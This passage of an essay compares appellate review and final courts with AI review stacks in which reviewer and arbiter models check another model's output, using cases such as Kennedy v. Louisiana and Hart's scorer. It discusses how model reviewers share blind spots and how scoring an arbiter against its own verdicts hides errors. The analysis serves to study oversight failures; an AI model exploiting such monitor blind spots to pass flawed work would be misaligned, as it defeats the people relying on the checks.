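# Uncorrectable errors by final courts and shared blind spots across levels of review, in law and in AI

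## How layered review works in courts and in AI systems

In layered review, one decision-maker checks another's work before the result becomes final. In law, a trial court decides a case, an appeals court may change the outcome, and a supreme court may change it again. AI developers now build similar systems from language models. One model produces a piece of work, other models look for faults in it, and a final model decides whether to release it. Both kinds of system rely on the next reviewer to catch mistakes that the previous one missed. Each level of review is called a tier, and the last tier, whose decision no ordinary appeal can change, is called the apex.

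### One case through three courts

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), a dispute over a job in North Carolina, shows how the tiers of the American federal courts work together. In 1975, Bessemer City set out to hire a recreation director. A committee of four men and one woman, Auddie Boone, interviewed eight applicants. The only female applicant was Phyllis Anderson, a 39-year-old schoolteacher. The four men voted for Donald Kincaid, a 24-year-old with a recent degree in physical education. Boone voted for Anderson, who later sued under Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination.

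The trial judge heard Anderson, Kincaid and all five committee members over two days. The judge found that Anderson was better qualified, that the men were biased against hiring a woman, and that their stated reasons for their choice were a pretext. One of them had testified that the job would be "real hard" for a woman. The interviews also mattered a great deal. Anderson testified that the committee had asked whether her husband approved of her applying, and Boone testified that the other applicants had not been asked a similar question. Boone did admit telling the newly married Kincaid that his bride wouldn't mind, but the judge took that as a joke. The judge ruled for Anderson and awarded her $30,397 in back pay plus lawyers' fees.

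The city appealed, as a party that loses a federal trial is normally entitled to do, according to U.S. Courts' *Appeals*. Three judges decide the appeal together. They may affirm the decision, which leaves it standing, or reverse it, which sets it aside. They may also remand the case, which the Judicial Learning Center explains as sending it back to the trial court for further action. The affirmance rate at each level of review is the share of decisions left standing. *The Futility of Appeal* (2005) notes that appeals courts almost always affirm, while the Supreme Court typically reverses the cases it hears.

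In Anderson's case, the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, which covers North Carolina, took the less usual course and reversed in 1983. Its judges thought the job was mainly to run an athletic program, for which Kincaid had the training, and they took Boone's remark as proof that the committee had asked at least one man about his wife. Anderson then went to the Supreme Court, which reversed the Fourth Circuit in March 1985. That May, ten years after the hiring, the Fourth Circuit's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985) ended the case with one sentence, which held that in light of the Supreme Court's opinion, the trial court's judgment "must be affirmed".

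### The record and deference

None of the appeals judges had heard Boone speak. Higher courts are largely confined to the record, meaning the evidence and documents from the first tier. The Ninth Circuit's *The Appeal Process* warns litigants that they "can't present new evidence or testimony" on appeal. Any gap or falsehood in the record therefore carries over to every later court.

Higher courts also owe the trial judge deference, which means they must accept the judge's findings of fact unless those findings are clearly wrong. In federal civil cases, this duty comes from Rule 52(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The Supreme Court has held that a finding is "clearly erroneous" when the reviewing judges have a "definite and firm conviction" that there was a mistake. They cannot overturn a finding just because they would have weighed the evidence differently. If the evidence permits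 two views, the trial judge's choice between them cannot be clear error.

The justices gave more than one reason for this. Only the trial judge sees the witnesses and hears their tone of voice, and the justices wrote that it was "impossible to tell from the paper record" whether Boone had been joking. But they applied the rule to documents as well, where demeanor doesn't matter. There they relied on the trial judge's experience in finding facts and the burden to the parties of arguing the facts twice. They also claimed that fully weighing the evidence a second time would very likely add only negligibly to accuracy while using a huge amount of resources, but they cited no measurement for this. Justice Blackmun, who agreed with the result, declined to endorse deference in purely documentary cases, and several appeals courts had earlier held that no deference was due there. The disagreement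 matters for AI systems because a reviewing model usually has only documents to go on, so anyone who adds one is assuming that a second reading is worth the resources it uses.

The Supreme Court asked whether the trial judge's findings were clearly wrong and concluded that they were not. It did not decide whether the committee had in fact discriminated. The justices found neither reading of the recreation director's duties illogical, and wrote that they would have been inclined to uphold either one had a trial judge adopted it. They expressly said that they knew no better than the Fourth Circuit what had happened in Bessemer City.

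### Precedent and the choice of cases

The Supreme Court's rulings on questions of law are binding precedent. Lower courts must follow them in later cases "no matter how misguided" their judges think they are, in the Court's words, quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). Bradley and Grove write in *Disfavored Supreme Court Precedent in the Lower Federal Courts* that only the Supreme Court may ask whether one of its past decisions was a mistake. The Court has told the appeals courts to keep applying a precedent until the Court itself overrules it, even if it has since rejected the reasoning behind that precedent.

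Bradley and Grove sampled appeals decisions on three doctrines from which the Supreme Court had visibly backed away, and found that judges generally still treated the old rulings as law and seldom tried to guess what the Court would do next. Lower courts do not always follow precedent, however. In August 2025 Justice Gorsuch complained that the Court had intervened three times within weeks in cases that its precedents already controlled, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lower court clashes with the Supreme Court are exploding*.

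The Supreme Court also chooses its cases. A losing party has 90 days to petition for a writ of certiorari, the order by which the Court agrees to review a decision. Under Rule 10 of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rules of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026), the Court grants review only for "compelling reasons", such as conflicts between courts and important questions of federal law that it has yet to settle. It rarely grants a petition based only on a claim that the lower court got the facts wrong or misapplied a correctly stated rule.

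With this in mind, Anderson's lawyers argued in LDF's *Anderson v. Bessemer City Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, among other things, that the appeals courts disagreed about whether Rule 52(a) let them second-guess a trial judge's view of the witnesses. If the justices had denied the petition, the Fourth Circuit's reversal would have stood and Anderson would have lost. According to Judicature, a journal published at Duke University, the Court hears a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of cases that lower federal courts handle each year. A decision has finality once no further ordinary review is available, and most decisions reach that point well below the Supreme Court.

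### A review stack made of models

In an AI review stack, one or more models check another model's output before it takes effect. Suppose a company asks a model for a research report on whether a certain drug prevents strokes. The model searches the literature and writes the report. Two reviewer models then each check the draft for errors, reading it along with the sources and notes behind it. Either can send the draft back with objections. Once both have passed it, an arbiter model reads it and either returns it or releases it to the company. The arbiter is the apex of this stack, and nobody checks the report after its verdict.

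Working AI systems have a similar structure. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that turns a research problem into a finished machine-learning paper. One agent (a model with a set task and tools) criticizes the draft, and another runs extra experiments to answer the criticism. A "meta-review" agent then approves the manuscript or sends the project back for more work. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, in which five automated reviews of each paper go to a model acting as area chair, the official who decides whether a conference accepts a paper. A person can also make the final decision. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) describes a range of roles for AI in peer review, from helping authors, to reviewing papers for a human who decides,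 to running the process without humans.

Yamada and colleagues also measured how often their automated reviewer accepted weak papers. They gave it papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in a year too recent for the model to have seen the outcomes in training. It accepted 52 percent of the papers that the conference had rejected. The comparable figure for human reviewers, from a 2021 experiment at another conference, was 17 percent, though the humans rejected far more of the papers that deserved acceptance. A reviewer's miss rate is the probability that it passes something wrong. A rate of 52 percent is high, but it is only a rough measure of missed errors because conferences reject many papers that contain no mistake.

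### Two differences between the courts and the stack

An appeals court reviews only what a losing party brings to it. If that party misses an error or can't afford to appeal, the error stands. Some errors can't be appealed at all. For example, the government may not appeal an acquittal in a criminal case. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, treats this selectiveness as the system's strength, because appeals use what litigants know about where the court went wrong, and the higher court has to hear only some of the cases. In the example stack, every report passes through every tier, whether or not anyone suspects a fault. But nobody in the stack has lost anything, so the reviewers have to find a faulty sentence in a report without an aggrieved party to point it out.

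The tiers' decisions also combine differently. In court, the last decision replaces the earlier ones, so a correct ruling by the trial judge doesn't protect against a higher court that gets the case wrong. In the example stack, any tier can stop the report, so a false claim about the drug reaches the company only if both reviewers and the arbiter miss it. But a single mistaken objection can also hold up a sound report. Both effects depend on the arbiter being unable to overrule the reviewers; if it could, the stack would behave more like a court.

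A small experiment by Zietsman (2026), an independent software researcher, suggests how adding a different model can improve review. Zietsman planted errors in short programs and had four AI models review each program five times. One program swapped the fuel reserves that international aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Three of the models missed the swap in every run, and the output of one of them, Claude, described the swapped values as the correct rule. Google's Gemini caught the swap all five times. In a stack where any tier can block, including Gemini as one of the reviewers would have been enough to stop this error.

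### What layering is meant to achieve

Lawyers usually give appeals two purposes, correcting errors and declaring the law (Oldfather 2010, *Error Correction*). Correction works partly through the threat of appeal. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that judges who expect a bad decision to be appealed have a reason to make a better one, and that this benefit comes without the expense of an appeal when none is brought. Declaring the law serves uniformity, the aim that people in different places live under the same rules. According to Bradley and Grove, binding precedent also protects predictability and the legitimacy of the courts.

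These aims can conflict. When the highest court adopts a bad rule, precedent requires every lower court to apply it, including judges who can see that it is a mistake. The Supreme Court's way of choosing cases can also leave errors in place, because an error that every appeals court shares produces no conflict between them and so lacks one of the main grounds for review. Deference to trial judges' findings, by contrast, gives up some uniformity. Two judges could hear the evidence in Anderson, reach opposite findings, and both be affirmed.

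Oldfather argues that many legal questions have no single right answer, so "error" often has no clear meaning. He would have appeals courts settle a narrower dispute between the parties over whether the trial court handled the case properly. His objection has less force against a report on a drug, because what a clinical trial found is a matter of fact, but it still applies where the report has to judge how strong the evidence is. Uniformity is easy to achieve in layered AI review because one arbiter can apply the same standard to ten thousand reports, but any flaw in that standard will affect all of them.

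### Two ways for review to fail

A final court's judgment takes effect even when it is wrong. Justice Robert Jackson remarked in 1953 that the Supreme Court's finality does not come from being infallible. Similarly, if the arbiter sends the company a false report, the report stands unless someone has provided a way to withdraw it.

If reviewers' errors were independent, they would seldom all miss the same thing. But tiers of review can also be wrong for the same reason, so that their errors are correlated and fall on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Another of Zietsman's programs broke a medical coding rule that a code for the external cause of an injury may not be listed as a patient's principal diagnosis. The four models reviewed the program twenty times in total and missed the error every time, but a test that Zietsman had written from the coding rule itself caught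 it. The experiment was small, its errors were chosen to be hard to see from the program code alone, and two of the four models came from the same family.

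## Why a final decision can still be wrong

Justice Jackson made his remark about infallibility in *Brown v. Allen* (1953). Prisoners convicted in state courts had asked federal judges for habeas corpus, a court order that tests whether a detention is lawful. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, the Supreme Court held that federal trial judges could review state proceedings thoroughly even if it had declined to hear the prisoner's appeal. Jackson agreed with the outcome but objected that convicts were in effect getting a new trial before a different court.

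Jackson argued that whenever one court reviews another, it will reverse some of the decisions because the people on the two courts differ in outlook. A reversal, he wrote, "is not proof that justice is thereby better done". If there were a super-Supreme Court, it would reverse a substantial proportion of his own court's reversals of state courts. He concluded that "we are infallible only because we are final".

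People often misquote Jackson's line. Popik, in *The Supreme Court isn't final because it's supreme*, collects versions in which the Court is "right because it is final", a much stronger claim. That wording means the justices could not have been wrong, whereas Jackson's "infallible" is ironic and means that nobody has the authority to find them wrong. However, reversals by Jackson's imagined higher court wouldn't give an error rate for the Supreme Court. By his own reasoning, they would also reflect a difference in outlook, so they would show only that the result depends on who decides last.

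Finality is different from infallibility, which would mean that the decision-maker is always correct. Jackson noted in the same opinion that a judgment usually binds the parties "even if new facts are discovered", apart from limited chances of a new trial. That rule would be pointless if final judgments were never mistaken.

*Hart on Judicial Discretion* (Shiner, 2011) discusses an example from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin that helps to separate finality from correctness. A lieutenant tells a sergeant to take the five most experienced men on patrol. If nobody will review the sergeant's choice, it is final, but it is still wrong if a more experienced man is left behind. Had the order been to pick any five men, the choice would have been just as final, but any five would have been correct.

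### Hart's scorer

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart worked out this distinction for courts in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He starts with a game that has no official scorer. The players apply the scoring rule themselves and mostly agree. Then they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. A player's own count no longer affects the result, and in this sense the score is what the scorer says it is. But the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. A scorer who is mistaken, drunk or dishonest can still get the score wrong, for example by recording a run in cricket when the batsman never moved.

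Suppose both sides in a match make 200 runs, but the scorer credits the side batting second with an extra run that nobody ran. The scorebook shows 201 for that side, and it wins. A spectator who kept a careful count says that the second side made only 200. The spectator is right about the runs, and would be wrong only to claim that the match had officially ended in a tie.

Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses to record. Suppose the same things happen on the field and the scorer again records 201. A spectator who says 200 has at most made a wrong prediction of what the scorer would write. The scorer can't have made a mistake, because the rule allows any entry. Someone who looked only at the score books could not tell the two games apart, since in both the official score always matches the scorer's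 entry. But in cricket the players and the scorer use a rule to judge whether an entry is correct.

Hart points out that letting the players appeal to a higher official would not remove the risk, because the appeals have to end with somebody, and that person is fallible too. He adds that the game is still cricket despite an occasional bad ruling, but if bad rulings become frequent, or the scorer rejects the scoring rule and the players go along with it, they are no longer playing cricket. He does not say how many bad rulings are too many.

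### The argument and the realist reply

Applied to a final court, Hart's argument runs roughly as follows:

Premise 1: A standard for the decision, such as a statute or what actually happened, exists apart from the court's ruling.

Premise 2: The judge's task is to apply that standard.

Premise 3: Anyone who applies a standard can misapply it, so a ruling can miss it.

Premise 4: Finality changes what a ruling does to people's rights and duties. It does not change whether the ruling meets the standard.

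Conclusion: A final ruling can be wrong.

The best-known objection is that the law is whatever the last court says it is. This view is associated with the American legal realists, who stressed in the early twentieth century how much freedom judges have in deciding cases. Hart traces it to Bishop Hoadly's remark that whoever has absolute authority to interpret the laws is the true lawgiver. Hart grants the realists that once a supreme court has ruled, saying it was wrong changes nobody's legal position, so it is fair to ask what the word "wrong" adds.

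The realist objection is mainly to the claim that a standard exists apart from the ruling. Hart answers that the realist view can't be true of all law, because rules are needed to make certain people a court. Without such rules, a judge's decision would have no more authority than a passer-by's. The realist view is also of no use to judges. A lawyer can advise a client by predicting what the court will do, but a judge who asks what the law requires is not trying to predict their own answer. Benjamin Cardozo, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1921 that judges have "the power, though not the right" to ignore a statute (quoted in Suber, *Paradox of Self-Amendment*). A realist who denies that the standard exists can't make that distinction.

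A realist might reply that a court which ignored a statute and got away with it would have made new law. Hart partly agrees. If most judges did this and everyone accepted it, the legal system would have turned into scorer's discretion. But that possibility doesn't show that it has happened, just as the possibility that people might all start breaking their promises tomorrow is no reason to think that promises don't bind anyone today.

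The comparison with cricket is weakest on precedent. The phantom run counts in only one match, but a supreme court's misreading of a statute becomes the rule for later cases, and a lower court that applies it is following the law. Hart concedes that courts make law on a scale that no scorer does. The realist therefore has a strong case about what the law is after the ruling. But the judges had an existing statute to interpret, and whether they read it correctly is a separate question.

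Realists also doubt that judges apply rules. They think judges decide by hunch and then look for a rule that fits. Hart accepts that some decisions may be made this way, but compares most of them to the moves of an experienced chess player, who follows the rules without thinking about them and would cite them if challenged. Hart's conclusion requires only that judges have a duty to apply the standard, however hard any particular judge tries. The drunk scorer isn't trying very hard, but his score is still wrong. If nearly all judges stopped trying, the first premise would eventually fail, because on Hart's account the standard itself would cease to exist.

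Where there is a standard for a correct decision, a court will almost certainly miss it sometimes. David Neuberger, a former president of the UK Supreme Court, says in Prospect's *When judges change their minds* (2020) that he wrote or joined judgments there which he now thinks are wrong. He sat on more than 250 cases, and finds it absurd to think anyone would get so many right. Even a judge who was right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, would have only about an 8 percent chance of getting all 250 right.

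### Whether finality makes a ruling true

There is a more technical objection to the premise that making a decision final does not make it correct. The philosopher John Searle observed that an umpire who calls "You are out" both reports that the player is out and makes it so. *Final But Not Infallible* (1998) describes a paradox that the theorist Dick Ruiter drew from this. If a judge declares an innocent person guilty, the declaration makes the person guilty, so the judge's report of guilt appears to be true, and every false verdict would make itself true in the same way.

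The paper resolves this by separating two arguments in which the judge takes part. The first is between the parties, and the judge's declaration ends it. In the second, the judge must give the parties reasons why the verdict is right in law, and those reasons can fail to justify it. "Guilty" can mean that a court has convicted someone or that the person committed the crime, and the declaration creates only the conviction.

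Kristan (2016), in *A Paradox of Hart's Fallible Finality*, raises a related objection. If a wrong final decision binds people, then it is sometimes legally correct to do what is legally incorrect, which looks like a contradiction. He tests three ways to resolve it and finds that none supports Hart's distinction. In *Another way to meet Hart's challenge* (2018), he concludes that final decisions are not legally fallible at all. He argues that judges present their decisions as agreeing with authoritative legal sources, and that a critic of a final decision challenges that presupposition but does not prove a legal error.

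The cricket match suggests that the contradiction is only apparent, because each use of "correct" refers to a different act under a different rule. The scorer broke the rule on when to record a run. The league correctly followed another rule when it awarded the win by the score book. Even someone who prefers Kristan's account has to compare the decision with its sources to criticize it, so the dispute is over whether to call the mismatch a legal error.

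Calling a supreme court wrong can have consequences, because a legislature can change the law in response. As Hart notes, a legislature that does so accepts that the decision was valid without accepting that it was correct. *The Claim of Judicial Finality* argues that the U.S. Supreme Court's constitutional rulings have been less final over more than two centuries than justices and scholars often claim, partly because the Court makes mistakes.

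### When the standard gives no answer

Hart's argument applies only where the standard settles the case. In his example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car, because the people who made the rule never considered one and never decided how much quiet they would give up for children's play. A judge who has to rule on the toy car must choose, because the rule does not contain an answer. Dajović recounts in *Hart's judicial discretion revisited* that Hart thought judges sometimes find the law and sometimes make it. Hart still did not regard the choice as arbitrary. Choosing a martini over a sherry is a matter of taste, but a judge's discretion calls for reasons that others could accept, so a ruling on the toy car can be unwise even though it is not a legal mistake.

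How far a final court can err depends on one's theory of interpretation. Scavuzzo (2025), in *Interpreting Interpretative Errors*, compares the main theories. If every legal text has a fixed meaning, any departure from it is an error. Skeptics hold that interpreters choose among the meanings the legal community would accept, so in their view a court errs only when it misjudges which meanings those are. On the mixed view, which Scavuzzo attributes to Hart, a court can err about a clear text but has a choice when the text is unclear. A final court can therefore make mistakes on all three views.

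Courts can also have the power to change the law, and they rarely announce that they are using it. Endicott (2007), in *Adjudication and the Law*, discusses the imaginary case of Mrs. Sorenson, who took a generic drug that injured her. Eleven manufacturers carelessly sold the drug, and she can't prove whose pills she took. Suppose the law has always required such proof, but the court makes each company pay according to its share of the market. If the court had authority to change the requirement, its departure from the old law is not a mistake of the kind Hart describes. Endicott would distinguish old law from new by asking which of the court's reasons the legal system had committed judges to act on before the decision.

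The facts of a case are still determinate. In the Bessemer City case, Boone either was or wasn't joking, even though no higher court could discover which.

### Evidence that a final decision was wrong

The strongest evidence that a final decision was wrong is usually an external fact that contradicts what the court found, such as a supposed murder victim who turns up alive or a DNA test that rules out the convicted man. Such evidence doesn't depend on anyone's legal opinion. But it shows an error only where the decision rested on that fact, and it doesn't show that the judge reasoned badly. Dei Vecchi's *Judicial rulings with false factual premises* uses the example of Dmitri Karamazov, whom a court in Dostoevsky's novel convicts of killing his father, though he is innocent. If the trial was fair and the evidence sufficient, as Dei Vecchi supposes, the verdict is false but the judge made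 no error in weighing the proof. This matters for improving courts, because replacing the judge would not have helped Dmitri.

A court can overlook a law or document that was already in force or available, as the U.S. Supreme Court did with a federal military law in *Kennedy v. Louisiana*. If the overlooked source was binding and would have reversed the result, it is close to conclusive evidence that the decision was wrong. If the court could have reached the same result after considering the source, the oversight discredits part of its reasoning but does not settle whether the outcome was wrong.

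An internal contradiction is easier to find, because a reader needs only the decision itself. If a judgment relies on a witness being in the room in one place and elsewhere at the same moment in another, one of those statements is false. The reader can't tell which, and the result may still be right for some other reason. Dei Vecchi distinguishes internal justification, which requires that a ruling's conclusion follow from its premises, from external justification, which requires that the premises themselves have adequate support. A contradiction damages the argument, but it is weak evidence about who should have won.

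Later repudiation, when a court abandons its own earlier ruling, is the weakest of the four kinds on its own. Jackson's explanation of reversals applies to it directly, because the later court consists of different people. Values also change. Neuberger writes that a legal principle that suited earlier practices can become out of date, and a court that drops it for that reason need not think its predecessors misread the law. Scavuzzo similarly distinguishes errors *in* a practice, which breach its existing norms, from errors *of* the practice, where the norms themselves are criticized. A court can use the word "error" for either.

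How often a court repudiates its past decisions also depends on procedure. Until 1966 the law lords, then Britain's highest court, could not reconsider a point of law that their predecessors had decided, so the absence of overrulings before that date is no measure of how often they were wrong. The reasons for a repudiation are a better test. If the later court points to a fact, source or contradiction that was there all along, that shows the error, and a critic could have pointed it out on the day of the first ruling. If the later judges merely weigh the same considerations differently, the safest conclusion is that opinion has changed. The same test applies to the US Supreme Court's rejection of *Korematsu*, the 1944 decision that upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast.

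### An arbiter graded on its own verdicts

The arbiter in an AI review stack is in the scorer's position, because its verdict settles what happens to the drug report. Suppose the company also saves each verdict as the report's label, which is the answer it treats as correct when measuring its models. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the labels. Since every label copies the arbiter's verdict, the arbiter's measured accuracy is 100 percent, whatever it decided.

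This can hide many errors, as in a hypothetical case where 100 of 1,000 reports contain a false claim. The arbiter returns 40 of these and releases the other 60. It also releases 850 of the 900 sound reports and wrongly returns the other 50. It is right 890 times, so its true accuracy is 89 percent, and its true miss rate is 60 percent. The company's records show an accuracy of 100 percent and a miss rate of zero.

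The labels also distort the scores of other models. A perfect reviewer would disagree with the arbiter on the 60 false reports it released and the 50 sound ones it returned, so the company would rate that reviewer 89 percent accurate. A reviewer that made exactly the same mistakes as the arbiter would score 100 percent. If the company uses these scores to choose or train its reviewers, it will favor models with the same blind spots as the arbiter.

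Running the arbiter again on the same reports would measure only its consistency. Its verdicts might vary a little, which would bring the score below 100 percent, but a model can be consistent and wrong. Three of Zietsman's models missed the swapped fuel reserves every time. Replacing the arbiter with a newer model and counting how many old verdicts it reverses would recreate Jackson's super-Supreme Court. The count would measure how often the two models differ, and someone would still have to find out which was right.

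The company may reasonably let the arbiter set the standard for some questions, such as whether "promising" is too strong a word for a result that experts would describe in different ways. The arbiter's stored verdict can then serve as a house rule, much like a precedent, and a score against it measures conformity to that rule. But if the question is whether the clinical trial recorded fewer strokes among patients who took the drug, the company has to get the label from the trial's data, without asking the arbiter.

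## How final courts escape correction

Someone who can prove that a final court made a mistake still needs an authority to act on the proof. For the U.S. Supreme Court's mistakes, that authority is usually the Court itself. It can decline to hear a challenge, refuse to reconsider, or uphold the old ruling out of respect for precedent. Meanwhile, lower courts must keep applying the ruling.

### What protects a mistaken ruling

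The most basic reason final courts escape correction is that no higher court can review them. Anderson could ask the Supreme Court to undo the Fourth Circuit's decision, but when Bessemer City then lost, it had no higher court to appeal to. Congress can pass a new statute if the Court misreads an old one, but the usual view is that a misreading of the Constitution lasts until the Court overrules itself or the country amends the Constitution.

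The Court also chooses its cases, so it can leave an old ruling in place without having to defend it. The Death Penalty Information Center (2025), a nonprofit, counted 196 requests that year in which prisoners sentenced to death asked the Court to review a constitutional claim or delay an execution. The Court agreed to three. This shows how seldom even a prisoner facing execution gets a hearing, but it doesn't measure how often the Court ignores its mistakes, because many of the other claims may have been weak. Some rulings also make it hard for a challenge to arise. Once the Court forbids a punishment, prosecutors stop seeking it, so no state has a sentence to defend on appeal.

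According to The Washington Times (2008), a losing party has 25 days after the decision to ask for a rehearing, and the Court has almost never granted one. The petition goes to the same justices who decided the case, and it fails unless at least one justice in the majority is willing to reconsider. Evidence that emerges years later comes too late for a rehearing.

Even when the justices hear a challenge to an old ruling, they start with a presumption in its favor. The usual reason, which Justice Louis Brandeis gave in 1932, is that in most matters it is more important to settle the law than to settle it correctly. People sign contracts and legislatures write statutes based on past rulings, so a justice who thinks a precedent is wrong may still vote to keep it. But Brandeis wanted the Court to be more willing to correct its constitutional mistakes, because legislatures can rarely do so.

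Lower courts then repeat the error in new cases. Louis Fisher, a constitutional scholar, traces an example in *Acknowledging Judicial Errors*, published by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export* (1936), Justice George Sutherland relied on a speech from 1800 in which John Marshall, then a congressman, called the president the "sole organ" of the nation in its external relations. Sutherland took this to support an exclusive presidential power over foreign affairs. Marshall had only been defending President Adams for acting under a treaty, and scholars attacked the misreading immediately. In 2013, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., still relied on the sole-organ doctrine five times in one case. Its judges recognized that Sutherland's remark was dicta, meaning that the 1936 decision had not depended on it, but noted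 that the dicta came from the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court did not abandon the doctrine until 2015.

A final court can also replace a correct decision with a wrong one. Fisher's example is the *Reynolds* case of 1953, which three widows brought after their husbands died in the crash of an Air Force bomber. The government refused to hand over the accident report, which it said contained secrets. The trial judge and the appeals court both held that the judge had to read the report in private before accepting that claim. The Supreme Court accepted it without looking at the report. Fisher writes that the declassified copy the families obtained decades later contained no secrets but abundant evidence of Air Force negligence. The families went back to court alleging fraud, but the Supreme Court declined to take the case.

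The lower courts' approach would have exposed the problem in *Reynolds*, but further review by the Supreme Court removed that safeguard. The report's contents don't prove that the Court chose the wrong general rule, since there may be good reasons to keep some documents even from judges.

### The law that everyone missed

In June 2008 the Supreme Court overturned the death sentence of Patrick Kennedy, whom a Louisiana jury had convicted of raping his eight-year-old stepdaughter. In a 5–4 decision written by Justice Anthony Kennedy (no relation), the Court held that the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishments forbids execution for raping a child if the offender neither killed the victim nor intended to.

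The majority had two main grounds. The first was a "national consensus" among lawmakers. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, the justices noted that 44 of the 50 states had not adopted a law like Louisiana's and said that federal law did not authorize death for child rape either. The second was their own "independent judgment" about what the Constitution allows. They based this partly on warnings from social workers and victims' groups that a possible death sentence would make families less willing to report abuse and give rapists a reason to kill the only witness.

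The majority was wrong about federal law. When Congress revised the military's sexual-assault laws in 2006, it kept death as the interim maximum penalty for members of the armed forces who rape a child. An executive order in 2007 left the penalty available. Neither the parties nor any of the outside groups that filed briefs had mentioned this. Courts rely on each side to find whatever helps its case, but Louisiana's lawyers missed this law even though they had a strong reason to look for it.

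Dwight Sullivan, a colonel in the Marine Corps Reserve who ran a blog on military law called CAAFlog, pointed out the omission the weekend after the decision. The New York Times picked up the story, and the Justice Department publicly regretted that its lawyers had missed the law when the case was briefed. The correction took about a week and came from a specialist who had no part in the case.

### Why the Court refused to rehear the case

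Louisiana petitioned for a rehearing. The Bush administration, which had taken no position when the Court first heard the case, now supported the state. After reading further briefs, the justices denied the petition on October 1, 2008. They explained why in an order, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008), and added a footnote to the original opinion acknowledging that the opinion had "neither noted nor discussed" the military penalty.

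The five justices in the majority argued that the military penalty was irrelevant to whether civilians may face execution for the crime. They thought the better comparison was federal criminal law for civilians, which did not allow the death penalty for it. They also pointed out that military law had included death for rape since at least 1863, but the armed forces had not executed anyone since 1961. All six people then on the military's death row had committed crimes in which someone died. Congress's intentions in 2006 were unclear, because it had removed the word "death" from the text that defines the offense and left the punishment to courts-martial.

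Their last and weakest argument was that the Court had not mentioned the military penalty in earlier cases either, including *Coker v. Georgia* (1977), on the rape of adults. The justices in *Coker* may have thought the military penalty irrelevant, or they may have overlooked it, in which case the later Court was citing an earlier instance of its own mistake as support.

The administration argued that the ruling rested on "an erroneous and materially incomplete assessment" of the national consensus, according to CBS News' *High Court Won't Revisit Child Rape Case*. Louisiana and the Justice Department stressed that Congress and the president had acted recently, which made the military law evidence of what elected officials currently accepted, according to SCOTUSblog's *Final brief on Kennedy v. Louisiana*. SCOTUSblog's *The death penalty calculus is unchanged* reported that Louisiana also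 argued that without the consensus, the Court would have only the justices' own judgment, which Louisiana did not consider enough to strike down a state's law.

Reopening the case would have taken five votes, including at least one from the original majority. Only Justices Thomas and Alito voted for it. Justice Scalia and Chief Justice Roberts, who had dissented in June, voted against a rehearing because they thought it would be pointless. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Modifies Kennedy v. Lousiana* quotes Scalia's explanation that public opinion had been "irrelevant to the majority's decision", which ultimately rested on the justices' own judgment.

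The omission was a clear error, but it probably didn't decide the case. Even if federal law counted in Louisiana's favor, 44 states remained on the other side, and the military statute had no bearing on the warnings about unreported abuse. The five justices who had made the mistake concluded that it changed nothing, but the rehearing procedure was a poor test of this because it left them to judge the importance of their own error.

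### New laws written to bring the case back

In 2023 Florida became the first state since *Kennedy* to adopt the death penalty for child rape. Tennessee followed in 2024, Idaho, Oklahoma and Arkansas in 2025, and Alabama and Mississippi in 2026, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *At Suggestion of the Trump Administration, Mississippi Enacts New Capital Sexual Battery* (2026). A Mississippi legislator said the White House had suggested the state's bill as part of a national effort to get the Supreme Court to revisit the ruling.

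Mississippi's law allows judges to impose a death sentence "notwithstanding existing case law", and provides for resentencing to life without parole if the Supreme Court upholds its precedent. Florida's law has similar provisions. These clauses are meant to get around the shortage of cases by producing a death sentence that the state can defend on appeal, even though the Supreme Court has already forbidden such sentences.

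By August 2026 one Florida prosecution had reached the Supreme Court, though not as the law's supporters had planned. Fleischman (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, asked the justices to enforce *Kennedy* before his client, Johnny Ford, went to trial on charges of sexually abusing a child under 12. The trial judge, Cymonie Rowe, had refused to stop prosecutors from seeking the death penalty, holding that the state law bound her and that Ford could challenge it in the Florida Supreme Court if he was sentenced to death. A state appeals court then denied Ford relief because he had not shown irreparable harm. Fleischman argued that a defendant should not have to face a capital trial under a void law, and that Florida's own constitution requires its courts to follow the U.S. Supreme Court on cruel and unusual punishment.

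Judge Rowe also held that Florida's law was constitutional in any case. It requires a jury to find unanimously at least two of eleven aggravating factors, and in her view this cured the fault in Louisiana's law, which had allowed the death penalty too broadly. Her reading is hard to reconcile with *Kennedy*, where the justices ruled out the death penalty for any child rape in which the offender neither killed the victim nor meant to. Her order also shows that the duty to follow precedent is effective only if lower-court judges obey it or higher courts are willing to step in when they don't.

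A petition alone does not put *Kennedy* under review. If the Court does reconsider the ruling, mostly different justices will decide. ABA Journal's *Florida cases seeking death penalty for child sex abuse could test precedent* notes that all five justices in the majority have retired or died, while three of the four dissenters (Roberts, Alito and Thomas) remain. Jackson's warning about reversals would therefore apply to an overruling, which might reflect new members more than any discovery about the law.

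Florida's prosecutors argue that the new laws have made the 2008 finding of a national consensus outdated, though seven states is only one more than the six that had such laws in 2008. But the count could not be a fair measure of consensus after the ruling, because legislatures had little reason to pass laws that the Court had already declared unconstitutional. A ruling based on what legislatures do can therefore discourage the laws that would be evidence against it.

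### Korematsu and the difference between a case and a rule

Correcting a case undoes the result for the people involved, while correcting a rule stops courts from applying it to anyone else. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), these corrections came more than thirty years apart.

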